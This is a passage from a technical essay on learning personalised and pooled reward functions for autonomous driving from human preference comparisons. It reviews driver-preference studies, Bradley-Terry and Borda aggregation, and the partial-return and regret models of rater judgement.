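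Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so the correlation of 0.86 may also arise because people who have just enjoyed a ride say that it resembles their own driving. This matters to a manufacturer that wants to learn what people like by asking about their driving habits. A questionnaire filled in before the ride should predict what people want if they already have a picture of their own driving and look for a car that matches it, but it may predict much less if they first decide what they like and then claim it as their own style.

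The preference for caution also varied with the road, and was significant on only two of the four stretches. On another, where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, several participants had driven more defensively than the deliberately defensive car, and on average they preferred something less defensive than their own driving. One of them, who didn't know they were watching a replay of their own lane change, said it left more room than they would have. The statistical test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as separate observations, which makes the overall result look more certain than it is. Participants also had only four styles to choose from, so the one they preferred may not have been close to what they wanted.

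### Do people want a more cautious car?

Later studies have asked more people, but few measured all three things. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 French-speaking drivers short written scenarios that varied in road type, weather and traffic. For each scenario, participants gave the speed they would drive and the speed they would want from an automated car, assuming nobody would be fined for speeding. They tended to want the automated car to go slightly slower than they would drive themselves. The difference was larger among those who trusted automated cars least, and almost vanished among those who trusted them most.

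Both speeds in that study were people's own estimates, so it compares how they want to be driven with how they think they drive. If Basu and colleagues are right, the difference between the two should be small, as it was. The study doesn't show how far the desired speed is from the speed these people actually drive.

*Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) compared driving styles in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The 24 participants rode through villages and winding country roads in replays of one defensive and one aggressive human driver, and in a car steered by a machine-learning program. Participants found the defensive replay more comfortable than either of the others, especially on the harder stretches of road. In a separate session, they rated how natural each drive felt, which the researchers defined as how close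 it was to the participant's own driving. People who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive replay more natural. This rating reflects how they see their own driving and doesn't show that they would choose to be driven that way. Each human style also came from a single driver, so participants may have been reacting to that driver's other habits.

Some drivers don't want an automated car to drive more gently than they do. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred replays of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. The older drivers may have driven more slowly because their reactions had slowed, and seen no reason for an automated car to do the same.

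The clearest evidence that people differ in this respect comes from Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*. They trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people so that it could copy a new person's style and then make the copy more aggressive or more cautious. A second group of 24 people drove on a simulated two-lane highway and then rode in several versions of their own style. The copies matched their speed with about 94% accuracy. More than 20% of the group (at least five people) preferred the more aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% (at least seven) preferred the more cautious one. If a manufacturer copied each customer's driving and made it a little more cautious, as the average result in Basu and colleagues' study might suggest, it would move away from what the people who preferred the more aggressive version wanted.

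Schrum and colleagues looked for traits that might predict which driving style people prefer. Conscientious participants tended to favour the cautious version, and people who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version higher for competence and trust. The second result conflicts with earlier studies in which aggressive drivers wanted relatively cautious cars. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with so many traits and ratings to compare in 24 people, some of the correlations could be due to chance. They also found that people gave higher ratings to cars they thought drove like them, but the correlations, between 0.16 and 0.34, were much weaker than the 0.86 in the earlier study. The two sets of figures measure somewhat different things, but the weaker ones suggest that perceived similarity is only part of why people like a ride.

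### Corrections at the wheel

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite two studies in which people preferred a style like their own and two in which they preferred a more defensive one, and regard which style drivers prefer as an open question. They let drivers correct the car as it drove rather than trying to settle that question. Their system controls only the speed. It treats a pedal press or a change to the set speed as implicit feedback, meaning information about preferences that the driver gives without answering a question. Drivers tend to react late and overcorrect, so the system shifts each pedal correction to an earlier point on the road and averages it with the speed it had planned.

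The researchers, most of whom work at the carmaker Porsche, recruited 43 regular users of driver assistance. Each participant drove a winding 4.5-kilometre route in a moving simulator three times with a fixed version of the system, then three times with a version that had learned from their corrections to the first. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, with 34 people rating the learning version higher and six rating it lower. On the drives where participants were free to intervene, the share of time with a correction in force fell from 55% to 23%. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the fixed version had to come first to collect the corrections.

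This shows that the fixed system didn't match what drivers wanted, but not that drivers wanted different things from each other. The fixed version never exceeded the speed limit. When the limit dropped, it slowed down early enough to reach the new speed exactly at the sign, and when the limit rose, it sped up only after passing the sign. If all 43 people disliked this behavior in the same way, a single better speed profile could have satisfied them just as well. To find out, Schwager and colleagues would have had to let each person also try a profile learned from the other 42.

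### Agreement on collisions, disagreement on lanes

Fitted weights are more direct evidence because they show which features people disagree about. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 queries about short clips of simulated driving, and their fitted weights were very similar. Two people differed from the rest on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep up speed.

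The instructions may explain part of this agreement, because the researchers had told everyone that the goal was safe and efficient driving. The same ten people also judged clips of a robot tossing a ball towards two baskets, and for that task they could choose which basket was the target. Their weights for it fell into four distinct groups. People might also have split into groups on the driving task if they had been free to choose its goal.

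Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, found more mixed results in a driving simulation with five features. All ten participants gave similar weights to speed and to keeping clear of other cars, but their weights for staying near the centre of the lane and away from the edges of the road varied widely. This is plausible because nobody gains from a collision, whereas driving 20 centimetres off-centre on an empty road harms no one and is largely a matter of taste. Three people who tried a robotic exoskeleton for Bıyık's thesis showed a similar pattern. They all disliked gaits that held the pelvis too stiffly, but disagreed about how long and quick the steps should be.

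The driving result may overstate both how alike the participants were and how much their lane preferences differed. The program started each participant with weights learned in an earlier general round of 50 queries, which tends to make people look more alike than they are. The lane weights still varied widely, but some of that variation may reflect uncertainty rather than taste. If few of the clips differed much in lane position, the answers would not have determined those weights precisely, and two people with identical tastes could have ended up with quite different weights.

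Bıyık also tested whether people's preferences change with the behaviour of the cars around them. For instance, a driver might become less patient after another car cuts them off. Participants watched the car interact with another vehicle and then chose how the drive should continue. For each person, the program fitted two sets of weights and a rule for switching between them. The two sets were nearly the same, differing by only 6% to 12% in the average reward they gave to a set of trajectories. Bıyık calls the result inconclusive, partly because a simple simulation may not make anyone angry or frustrated enough to change their preferences.

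### Between people and within one person

If drivers differ, a reward fitted to one of them may suit another badly. But if each driver also varies from one occasion to the next, a reward fitted to a driver on Monday may suit the same driver badly on Friday. Statisticians compare the two kinds of variation with the ratio

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of different drivers' averages and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of one driver's behaviour around their own average. Suppose drivers' average time gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and each driver varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The ratio is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), so about 74% of the variation lies between drivers.

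Real figures for manual driving are in this range. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive a simulated motorway up to four times each, with a different share of automated trucks in the traffic each time. Differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variance in the main measures. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) attributes 75% of the remaining variation in following behaviour to stable differences between drivers, and 25% to the same driver responding differently when a situation recurs. In *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025), a measure of jerk stayed constant to within 2% to 20% during a drive but differed between vehicles.

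These shares depend on how varied the situations are. The four drives in Chen and colleagues' experiment took place on the same motorway within about an hour. Even so, raising the share of trucks from 20% to 80% cut the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds from 28.5% to 18.1%, because they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars and were now behind trucks more often. Each driver's own behaviour can vary more across more varied conditions. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites one study in which 65% of drivers behaved differently when speeding up and when slowing down, and another that traced most fluctuations in following behaviour to inconsistency within drivers rather than differences between them.

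All of these figures describe how people drive, and it would be a mistake to read them as preferences. For example, in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards for 42 drivers from recordings made on ordinary roads in Michigan. The rewards fell into four groups according to speed and distance. One group seemed to like driving slowly and close to the car ahead, but Sheng and colleagues point out that people usually drive this way in heavy traffic. Some of these drivers may have had a busier commute, and would presumably have been glad to go faster.

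There is much less evidence on how one person's preferences vary. In Basu and colleagues' study, the difference between people's own style and the style they preferred changed significantly from one stretch of road to another. Schwager and colleagues cite earlier recordings of everyday driving in which people regularly corrected the car in a few particular curves but not in similar ones, so even describing how a driver likes to take curves may be too general. Delmas and colleagues found their link between trust and speed by comparing different people at one moment, which doesn't show that someone who comes to trust an automated car will want it to go faster, although that seems likely.

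It is even harder to tell whether preferences last from week to week. Peng and colleagues saw their participants twice, about a week apart, but each person rated comfort on one day and naturalness on the other. To calculate the ratio above for preferences instead of driving, researchers would need many people to judge the same clips on several occasions.

### When the choice of rater decides how the car drives

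Suppose that 95% of drivers prefer a clip with no near miss to one with a near miss (the preference percentages here are invented). If a manufacturer asks nine drivers at random, a majority will prefer the near miss about once in 30,000 tries, so it hardly matters whom it asks. Now suppose that 55% prefer a car that keeps to the centre of its lane when passing a truck, and 45% prefer one that edges away. A majority of nine random drivers will prefer the car that edges away 38% of the time.

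A random sample of a thousand raters would get the second answer wrong only about once in a thousand tries. But a larger sample doesn't correct for skewed recruitment. Basu and colleagues recruited students, and Schwager and colleagues recruited in-house.

Lane position is one of the features on which Bıyık's participants differed most. A manufacturer has good reason to overrule the person who preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, but no such reason to overrule someone who prefers to keep the car slightly left of centre in its lane.

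The effect of a difference in weights also depends on where the weights lie. In the overtaking example, the ranking flips at a gap weight of −0.4. Two drivers with gap weights of −0.38 and −0.42 almost agree, yet a reward fitted to the first makes the car overtake and a reward fitted to the second makes it stay behind. Neither driver would mind the other's choice much, because both are nearly indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the first would choose overtaking 52% of the time and the second 48%. With gap weights of −0.2 and −0.7, the model predicts 69% and 23%. If those two drivers get the same reward, the car makes the same choice for both, and one of them gets a ride they would usually have turned down.

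## One reward per driver or one for all

When drivers want different things, a manufacturer can fit one pooled reward to all their answers, or fit several rewards and give each driver the one that suits them best. Pooling is the default because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that all the answers reflect the same reward plus noise. When that assumption is false, the fitting program still produces a reward, but it is a compromise between drivers who disagree, and nobody chose how to weigh their preferences.

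### What a pooled reward ranks first

Suppose a manufacturer records a brisk, a medium and a cautious drive along the same road and asks raters to compare them in pairs, showing each pair equally often. The raters fall into three groups (the shares are invented), and each rater answers according to their own ranking.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
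| 45% | Brisk | Medium | Cautious |
| 35% | Cautious | Medium | Brisk |
| 20% | Medium | Cautious | Brisk |

Brisk wins 45% of its comparisons with medium and with cautious, so it averages 45%. Medium wins 55% against brisk and 65% against cautious, an average of 60%. Cautious wins 55% against brisk and 35% against medium, which also averages 45%.

To see what the Bradley-Terry fit does with these answers, let $p_{ab}$ be the share of raters who prefer style $a$ to style $b$, let $G_a$ be the return that the program gives style $a$, and let $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. With unlimited answers, maximum likelihood means minimizing

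$$L=-\sum_{a\neq b}p_{ab}\,\log\sigma(G_a-G_b).$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to every return is zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial G_a}=\sum_{b\neq a}\big[\sigma(G_a-G_b)-p_{ab}\big]=0.$$

The fitted returns therefore predict the right average win rate for each style, though not always the right win rate for each pair. Suppose style $a$ has a higher return than style $b$. The model then predicts that $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time and does better than $b$ against every other style, so $a$ has a higher predicted average win rate. The predicted averages match the data, so $a$'s actual average is higher too. This means the pooled reward ranks the styles by average win rate.

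Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. With three options, each rater in effect gives one point to their first choice, half a point to their second and none to their last. Medium gets half a point from 80% of raters and a full point from 20%, so its average is 0.60, as before. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind the result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

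In the example, the medium style's fitted return is about 0.41 higher than those of the other two styles, which tie. A car trained on the pooled reward would drive in the medium style, although fewer people rank it first than either alternative. The fitted returns also don't show the disagreement. They would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent, picking medium over either alternative 60% of the time and choosing between the other two at random.

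Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward. The rater's identity is one example, and the day of the week could be another. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit combines answers from different hidden contexts by the Borda count. The proof assumes that all pairs are equally common, that the number of answers is unlimited and that the program can assign any return to each option. Real driving data may break all three assumptions. Adding a fourth style to the comparisons can change how the first three rank.

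### A fair compromise or a bland one

According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. Critics complain that this favours bland options.

Medium is easy to defend as a compromise in the three-style example, because nobody ranks it last and a majority prefers it to each of the other styles. Brisk has the most first-choice support, but 55% of raters like it least. A city choosing one style for its driverless buses would have good reason to pick medium. A manufacturer of private cars has less need to compromise, because it could give every customer their first choice, while the pooled reward gives 80% of them their second choice.

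The Borda count is harder to defend when some people have much more at stake than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback mostly from well-off students. These students would rather not read about a grant for low-income applicants, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

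The same thing could happen with cornering. Suppose brisk cornering is worth 1 to 80% of passengers and −10 to the other 20%, who get carsick. Its average value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so it does harm overall. But 80% of passengers prefer it to gentle cornering, so the pooled reward ranks it higher. If it were worth −2 to the carsick passengers instead, it would do good on average (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4), and passengers would give exactly the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options by average benefit, however many answers it collects. Noisy answers would not solve the problem here. If passengers erred as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they would still choose brisk cornering about 58% of the time in the case where it does harm.

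They also prove that the pooled reward does rank options by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This condition may roughly hold for small differences in lane position, but it is unlikely to hold for brisk and medium driving if people are divided over one but not the other.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers of language models replace each split vote with the majority's verdict before fitting. Developers usually don't present this as a decision, but it produces a different voting rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example, medium wins two, cautious one and brisk none, so cautious and brisk no longer tie. The change would matter at a junction where the car has no medium option and must either take a tight gap or wait.

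The Borda count can also give raters a reason to lie. Suppose instead that 45% rank the styles brisk, medium, cautious, 40% rank them medium, brisk, cautious, and 15% rank them cautious, medium, brisk. Medium wins by 0.70 to 0.65 over brisk. If the 45% pretend to like medium least, its score drops to 0.475 and brisk wins. In the original example, the same lie would backfire, because cautious would win with 0.675. Paid annotators have little reason to lie this way, but people rating the cars they will ride in might try it.

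Some of the lost information is easy to recover. Suppose each rater in the original example compares brisk with medium and then medium with cautious, and the manufacturer keeps each rater's two answers together. Then 45% choose brisk then medium, 35% choose medium then cautious, and 20% choose medium both times, which reveals the three groups. If every rater answers only one question, the manufacturer sees only the overall split on each question. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter in a population.

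Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of scores for each option as well as an average, so that developers can detect disagreement without knowing who gave which answer. They tested this on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the method explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A manufacturer that found a wide spread for brisk driving would know that people disagree about it but still have to decide what to do.

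### Groups, individuals, sliders and language models

One solution is to sort drivers into groups and fit a reward to each group. Someone then has to choose the number of groups. Sheng and colleagues sorted 42 drivers into four groups, a number they chose with a common technique called the elbow method. They plotted how far drivers lie from the centre of their group against the number of groups, and looked for the point where adding groups stops reducing that distance much. They judged that the curve flattened after four.

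New drivers also have to be placed in the right group. Sheng and colleagues tested this with up to ten stretches of car-following per driver, each at least 30 seconds long. With fewer than six stretches, they placed less than 60% of drivers correctly. Their best accuracy was 85.7%, but this was only six drivers out of seven, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. Scarce data is a common problem, since 36 of the 85 drivers in their data supplied no more than ten stretches.

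*STAGE* (2026) replaces groups with a continuous scale and learns style values from pairwise comparisons of drives. To save money, its designers used rules to decide the comparisons. The learned values agree with the rules, as expected, so the designers' choices enter through the rules instead of the number of groups.

Fitting a separate reward to each driver avoids groups altogether but makes scarce data a bigger problem. Suppose drivers' ideal gap weights vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and $n$ answers from one driver determine that driver's weight with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ (both figures are invented). Giving everyone the average weight leads to a mean squared error of 0.04. Relying only on the driver's own answers leads to an error of $1/n$, which is worse until the driver has answered 25 questions. The best approach is to blend the two, giving the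 personal estimate a share of

$$\frac{n}{n+25}.$$

After 25 answers, the blend has half the error of either estimate alone. The number 25 need not be arbitrary, because the manufacturer can estimate from data how much drivers differ and how noisy their answers are. Halpern and colleagues describe similar methods for language models, which build each user's reward from a few shared components, so that a handful of answers is enough to estimate a new user's mix.

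Passengers can also set the weights themselves. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single policy that takes four weights as input, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. The passenger can change them during the ride without retraining. In one simulated right turn, peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness and 0.9 m/s² with all of it on comfort. The system still drove poorly, completing an average of 57% of each test route.

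This brings back hand-tuning, now done by the passenger. It is less arbitrary than tuning by an engineer, because passengers adjust their own cars to their own tastes and can change a setting they don't like. But passengers control only four numbers. Surmann and colleagues set 29 others by hand, including those that define what the four settings mean. For example, the comfort setting penalizes abrupt changes of speed six times as heavily as abrupt changes of throttle. A passenger who minds sharp steering more than uneven speed has no way to set that preference.

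Many passengers would rather say "I'm tired" than adjust four weights. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5 to translate such remarks into numbers. Given the remark and a description of the traffic, GPT-5 generates weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. It also generates a preferred speed, limits on steering and acceleration, and a threshold for time to collision below which the car loses its safety reward. The researchers set upper bounds for conservative, neutral and aggressive driving in advance, and experts review the results.

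Five people who watched clips thought the resulting cars followed instructions better than two alternatives did. That doesn't show that GPT-5 chose the right weights, because many different weights could make a car look suitably hurried. One could test how arbitrary the weights are by giving the same instructions to another language model and another group of experts and comparing how the cars drive.

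### Personal and pooled rewards on held-out driving

If personal rewards capture something real about drivers, they should predict a driver's behaviour in situations that weren't used to fit them. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) tested this in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings from US Highway 101. They inferred a separate reward for each of 100 drivers, and a general reward from 150 clips of 20 vehicles. For each test clip, they took the three most likely trajectories under a reward and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual position after five seconds.

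| Test | Personal reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clips used for fitting | 1.57 m | 2.23 m |
| Held-out clips | 2.07 m | 2.68 m |
| Held-out clips, other cars' movements forecast | 2.32 m | 2.72 m |

The personal rewards were about 0.6 metres more accurate on held-out clips. But each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut that footage into 50 five-second clips, using 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. The clips total 250 seconds, so they must overlap. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring clips start about 1.1 seconds apart and share nearly four of their five seconds. Many of the clips used to test a personal reward therefore consisted mostly of footage already used to fit it, whereas the general reward was fitted mainly to other vehicles.

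Even without the overlap, a minute of driving is too short to separate a driver's habits from the effects of the surrounding traffic. The personal rewards may have another weakness. When the program had to forecast other cars' movements instead of reading them from the recording, the personal rewards lost about a quarter of a metre in accuracy and the general reward lost hardly any (last row of the table). A better test would fit a reward to a driver's Monday commute and use it to predict the same driver's Thursday commute.

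*Driving Like Yourself* comes closer, with about an hour of simulated driving from each of 50 people over four routes, two of which they drove eight times. The researchers adapted a pooled driving model to each person and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical distributions of behaviour. The pooled model scored 0.665 and the personal versions 0.680. Sorting drivers into aggressive, normal and conservative groups gave scores of only 0.61 to 0.62, lower than the pooled model's.

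The personal versions' advantage is small. On the same measure, two sets of drives by the same person score 0.94 and drives by two different people score 0.68, so a car adapted to its driver resembled that driver about as closely as another person would. About three-quarters of 50 participants still preferred the personal version to the pooled one, but that may be because it drove better in general, with a driving score of 70 instead of 58.

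Personal methods can also differ a lot from each other. Wang and colleagues compared their method, *Drive My Way*, with the four-weight method of Surmann and colleagues, but calculated the four weights from each driver's recorded driving instead of letting the driver set them. A classifier then judged which cluster of drivers each simulated drive belonged to. For two drivers in the training data and two outside it, *Drive My Way* matched the right cluster on 83% to 92% of routes, and the four-weight method on 25% to 58%. *Drive My Way* relies partly on a questionnaire about demographics and driving history, and some customers may object to a car that drives them the way people their age usually drive.

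All these tests measure how closely a car copies someone's driving, but many people don't want to be driven the way they drive. A fairer comparison for this question would have passengers ride in cars using a pooled reward, their own reward and a stranger's, without knowing which was which.

### Where style ends and safety begins

Personal rewards let passengers make choices that also affect people outside the car. Designers usually respond by keeping part of the reward the same for everyone, but they disagree about which part.

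| Work | Same for everyone | Varies with the driver or style |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Collision penalty | Speed, comfort, closeness to other cars, braking forced on others |
| Sheng and colleagues | Minimum gap of 2 metres | Preferred speed and following distance |
| Surmann and colleagues | Penalties for collisions, leaving the road, crossing lanes and speeding | Speed, comfort, efficiency, aggressiveness |
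| Wang and colleagues | The division into safety, efficiency and comfort | The weight of each, time-to-collision threshold, preferred speed, comfort limits |
| Muslimani and colleagues | All other weights | Overtaking and collision weights |

Muslimani and colleagues worked on a racing game, where a tiny collision penalty does no harm, but the other four teams designed their systems for roads. A minimum gap of 2 metres offers little protection at the speeds in Sheng and colleagues' data, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers that distance in 0.07 seconds. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this made the predictions more accurate than learning it. That is a good reason when the aim is to predict drivers, but it doesn't show how much a car should try to avoid a crash.

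Their reward also includes a term for how hard other vehicles have to brake because of what the driver does. Leaving it out made the predictions worse, which suggests that drivers care about inconveniencing others. One driver's reward gave this term so much weight that the model predicted an overtake on the right, because moving left would have slowed the car behind. Cars built with these personal rewards would copy each owner's consideration for others along with their taste in acceleration. An inconsiderate owner's car would keep forcing other people to brake, even though they had no say in how the car drives.

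Letting the safety terms vary can also affect the passenger's own safety. When Wang and colleagues used style-dependent weights, the car succeeded on 67% of test routes under aggressive instructions and 72% under conservative ones. With the weights fixed and only the thresholds varying, it succeeded on 71% in both cases. In an emergency-braking test, an aggressive instruction lowered one driver's score, which reflects infractions such as collisions, from 95 to 84. Three other drivers' scores dropped by two points or less.

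The law supplies a reason for some of the boundaries. Surmann and colleagues penalize speeding whatever the passenger wants, and their speed setting rewards driving at a target based on the limit, not above it. Following distance is more difficult because it affects both how relaxed the passenger feels and the risk of hitting the car ahead. A regulator could set a minimum gap penalty for every car and let people choose freely above it. The two drivers in the overtaking example have gap weights of −0.2 and −0.7. If the minimum penalty is 0.3, the first driver's car passes the truck and the second's stays behind. If it is 0.5, both stay behind, so the regulator's number now determines what the first car does, just as the designer's weight did before.

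A sensible principle is to let passengers decide whatever affects only them. These choices can't be set out in a fixed list of features, because whether a feature affects other people depends on the situation. Lane position affects a cyclist at the edge of the lane, and hard braking affects a car close behind.

Whatever the passenger can't control still needs a common reward. If the manufacturer learns it by asking road users to compare clips, the Bradley-Terry fit will again favour what most of them find acceptable. A cyclist terrified by close passes will count for no more than a driver who barely notices them, unless the manufacturer measures how much each minds in some other way.

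## What raters are asked and what their answers are taken to mean

Whether a manufacturer fits one reward or many, it has to decide what an answer means. A passenger who prefers one clip to another may be judging what happened during the clip, how good the car's decisions were, or how good a position the car is in at the end. The question, the clips and the permitted answers influence which of these the passenger judges, while the preference model determines which interpretation the fitting program uses.

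### Partial return, regret and change in expected return

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and so far the score has been the return of the clip. In the 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare three scores that could go into the formula. Two of them depend on how much reward is still within reach. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return available from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a clip of $T$ steps that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$:

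- Partial return is the reward collected during the clip, $\sum_t r_t$.
- Regret is how far the actions fall short of the best available ones, $\sum_t [V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)]$. Lower regret is better, so it enters the formula with a minus sign.
- Change in expected return is the reward collected plus the change in what is still within reach, $\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vehicle that loses 1 for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the drive. Suppose (the distances are invented) that it starts five moves from the goal and that coins disappear once collected. Driving straight to the goal is worth 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. It is now eight moves from the goal and can still get at most 42,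 so its expected return has changed by −1 + 42 − 45 = −4. In the other clip it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins. Its partial return is −3, but it can still get 48, so its expected return has not changed (−3 + 48 − 45 = 0).

A rater who judges by partial return picks the coins with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88, while one who judges by regret picks them with probability 0.02.

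When chance plays no part, as here, regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed. The two differ when chance affects the outcome. For example, the gamble from the discussion of identifiability wins 9 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe action worth 0. The gamble averages −0.5, so taking it is a mistake even when it wins.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
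|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, two coins | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Towards the goal, no coins | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble that happens to win | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overtaking on a blind bend and meeting no oncoming traffic is like winning the gamble. A rater judging the outcome would like the time saved, but one judging the decision would be horrified by the risk.

Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model in their 2022 study of preference models, give another example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The scrape is the only event in either clip that reduces the reward, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

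### Which model predicts people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested the models on a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the drive. Participants recruited online first learned these rewards as sums of money, so the researchers knew what reward the participants' answers should reflect. The participants then compared clips of up to three moves. The researchers dropped 58 of 143 participants for scoring poorly on a test about the game and another 35 for preferring to hit a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

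The regret model predicted these answers better than the partial return model. Its average loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of 56% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. These differences are small, and the gap between the two models might be even smaller on an ordinary set of clips, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

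Neither model is quite right. When the researchers fitted the weight of each part of the score to the data, the value of the clip's end state counted almost as much as the reward during the clip (0.94 to 1). The value of the start state counted about half as much as the regret model assumes. This fit had a loss of 0.55.

To see whether the choice of model affects behaviour, Knox and colleagues split the answers into smaller sets, fitted a reward to each and calculated the best policy under it. With about 20 to 90 answers per set, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did, though the regret model usually scored a little higher. The partial return model did this well only because the researchers had added queries in which one clip ends early. Without those queries, it produced policies worse than moving at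 random.

The regret model also has a theoretical advantage. An action has zero regret only if it is the best available, so with unlimited answers, the clips that people rank highest show the best action in every state. In the gamble, error-free raters who judge by regret would prefer the safe action to both winning and losing when the prize is 9, and would prefer both winning and losing to the safe action when it is 11. Error-free raters who judge by partial return would give the same answers for either prize.

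However, the model assumes that people can recognize the best action. Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to hold less well where raters lack expertise. A passenger, for example, may not know whether a car could safely have braked later. The fitting program must also recalculate the best possible behaviour each time it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that suits small grids where the reward is a weighted sum of features, but the calculation would be much harder in a driving simulator.

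### When misreading the answers does little harm

Most researchers assume partial return, and many of their controllers work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, the program learns the negative of each action's regret and uses that as the reward. The best action in any state then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so a controller that maximizes the total still chooses the best action each time. This is potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, which does not change the best policy.

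With a limited number of answers, the fit has errors. A constant added to every step can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length, so the program might score the best action in each state at 0.1 instead of 0. A car that can drive around the block would then do so forever, collecting 0.1 per step and never arriving. If the score is −0.1, the car would tend to end the drive early, even where carrying on would be better. One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the drive with a reward of zero, which pulls the scores of the best actions back towards 0.

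Treating the learned scores as a reward gave a different result from reading them correctly in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which approach would do better from whether the controller could gain reward by moving in a loop. So a designer who picks the wrong preference model will often get the same behaviour, and by the definition used here such a choice is not arbitrary. However, the simulated raters followed the regret model exactly, and the tasks were small grids.

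### Changing the raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit the model. They used the delivery game again and first taught everyone its rewards. In one experiment, they showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it but didn't tell people to use the number. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two measures, with practice rounds and corrections. In the last, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (to encourage partial return), and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (to encourage regret).

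The table gives the share of answers that agree with the model the researchers were aiming for.

| Change | People per group | Target model | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 39–42 | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| Score displayed | 42–43 | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
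| Training, then a different game | 10 | Regret | 73% | 73% |
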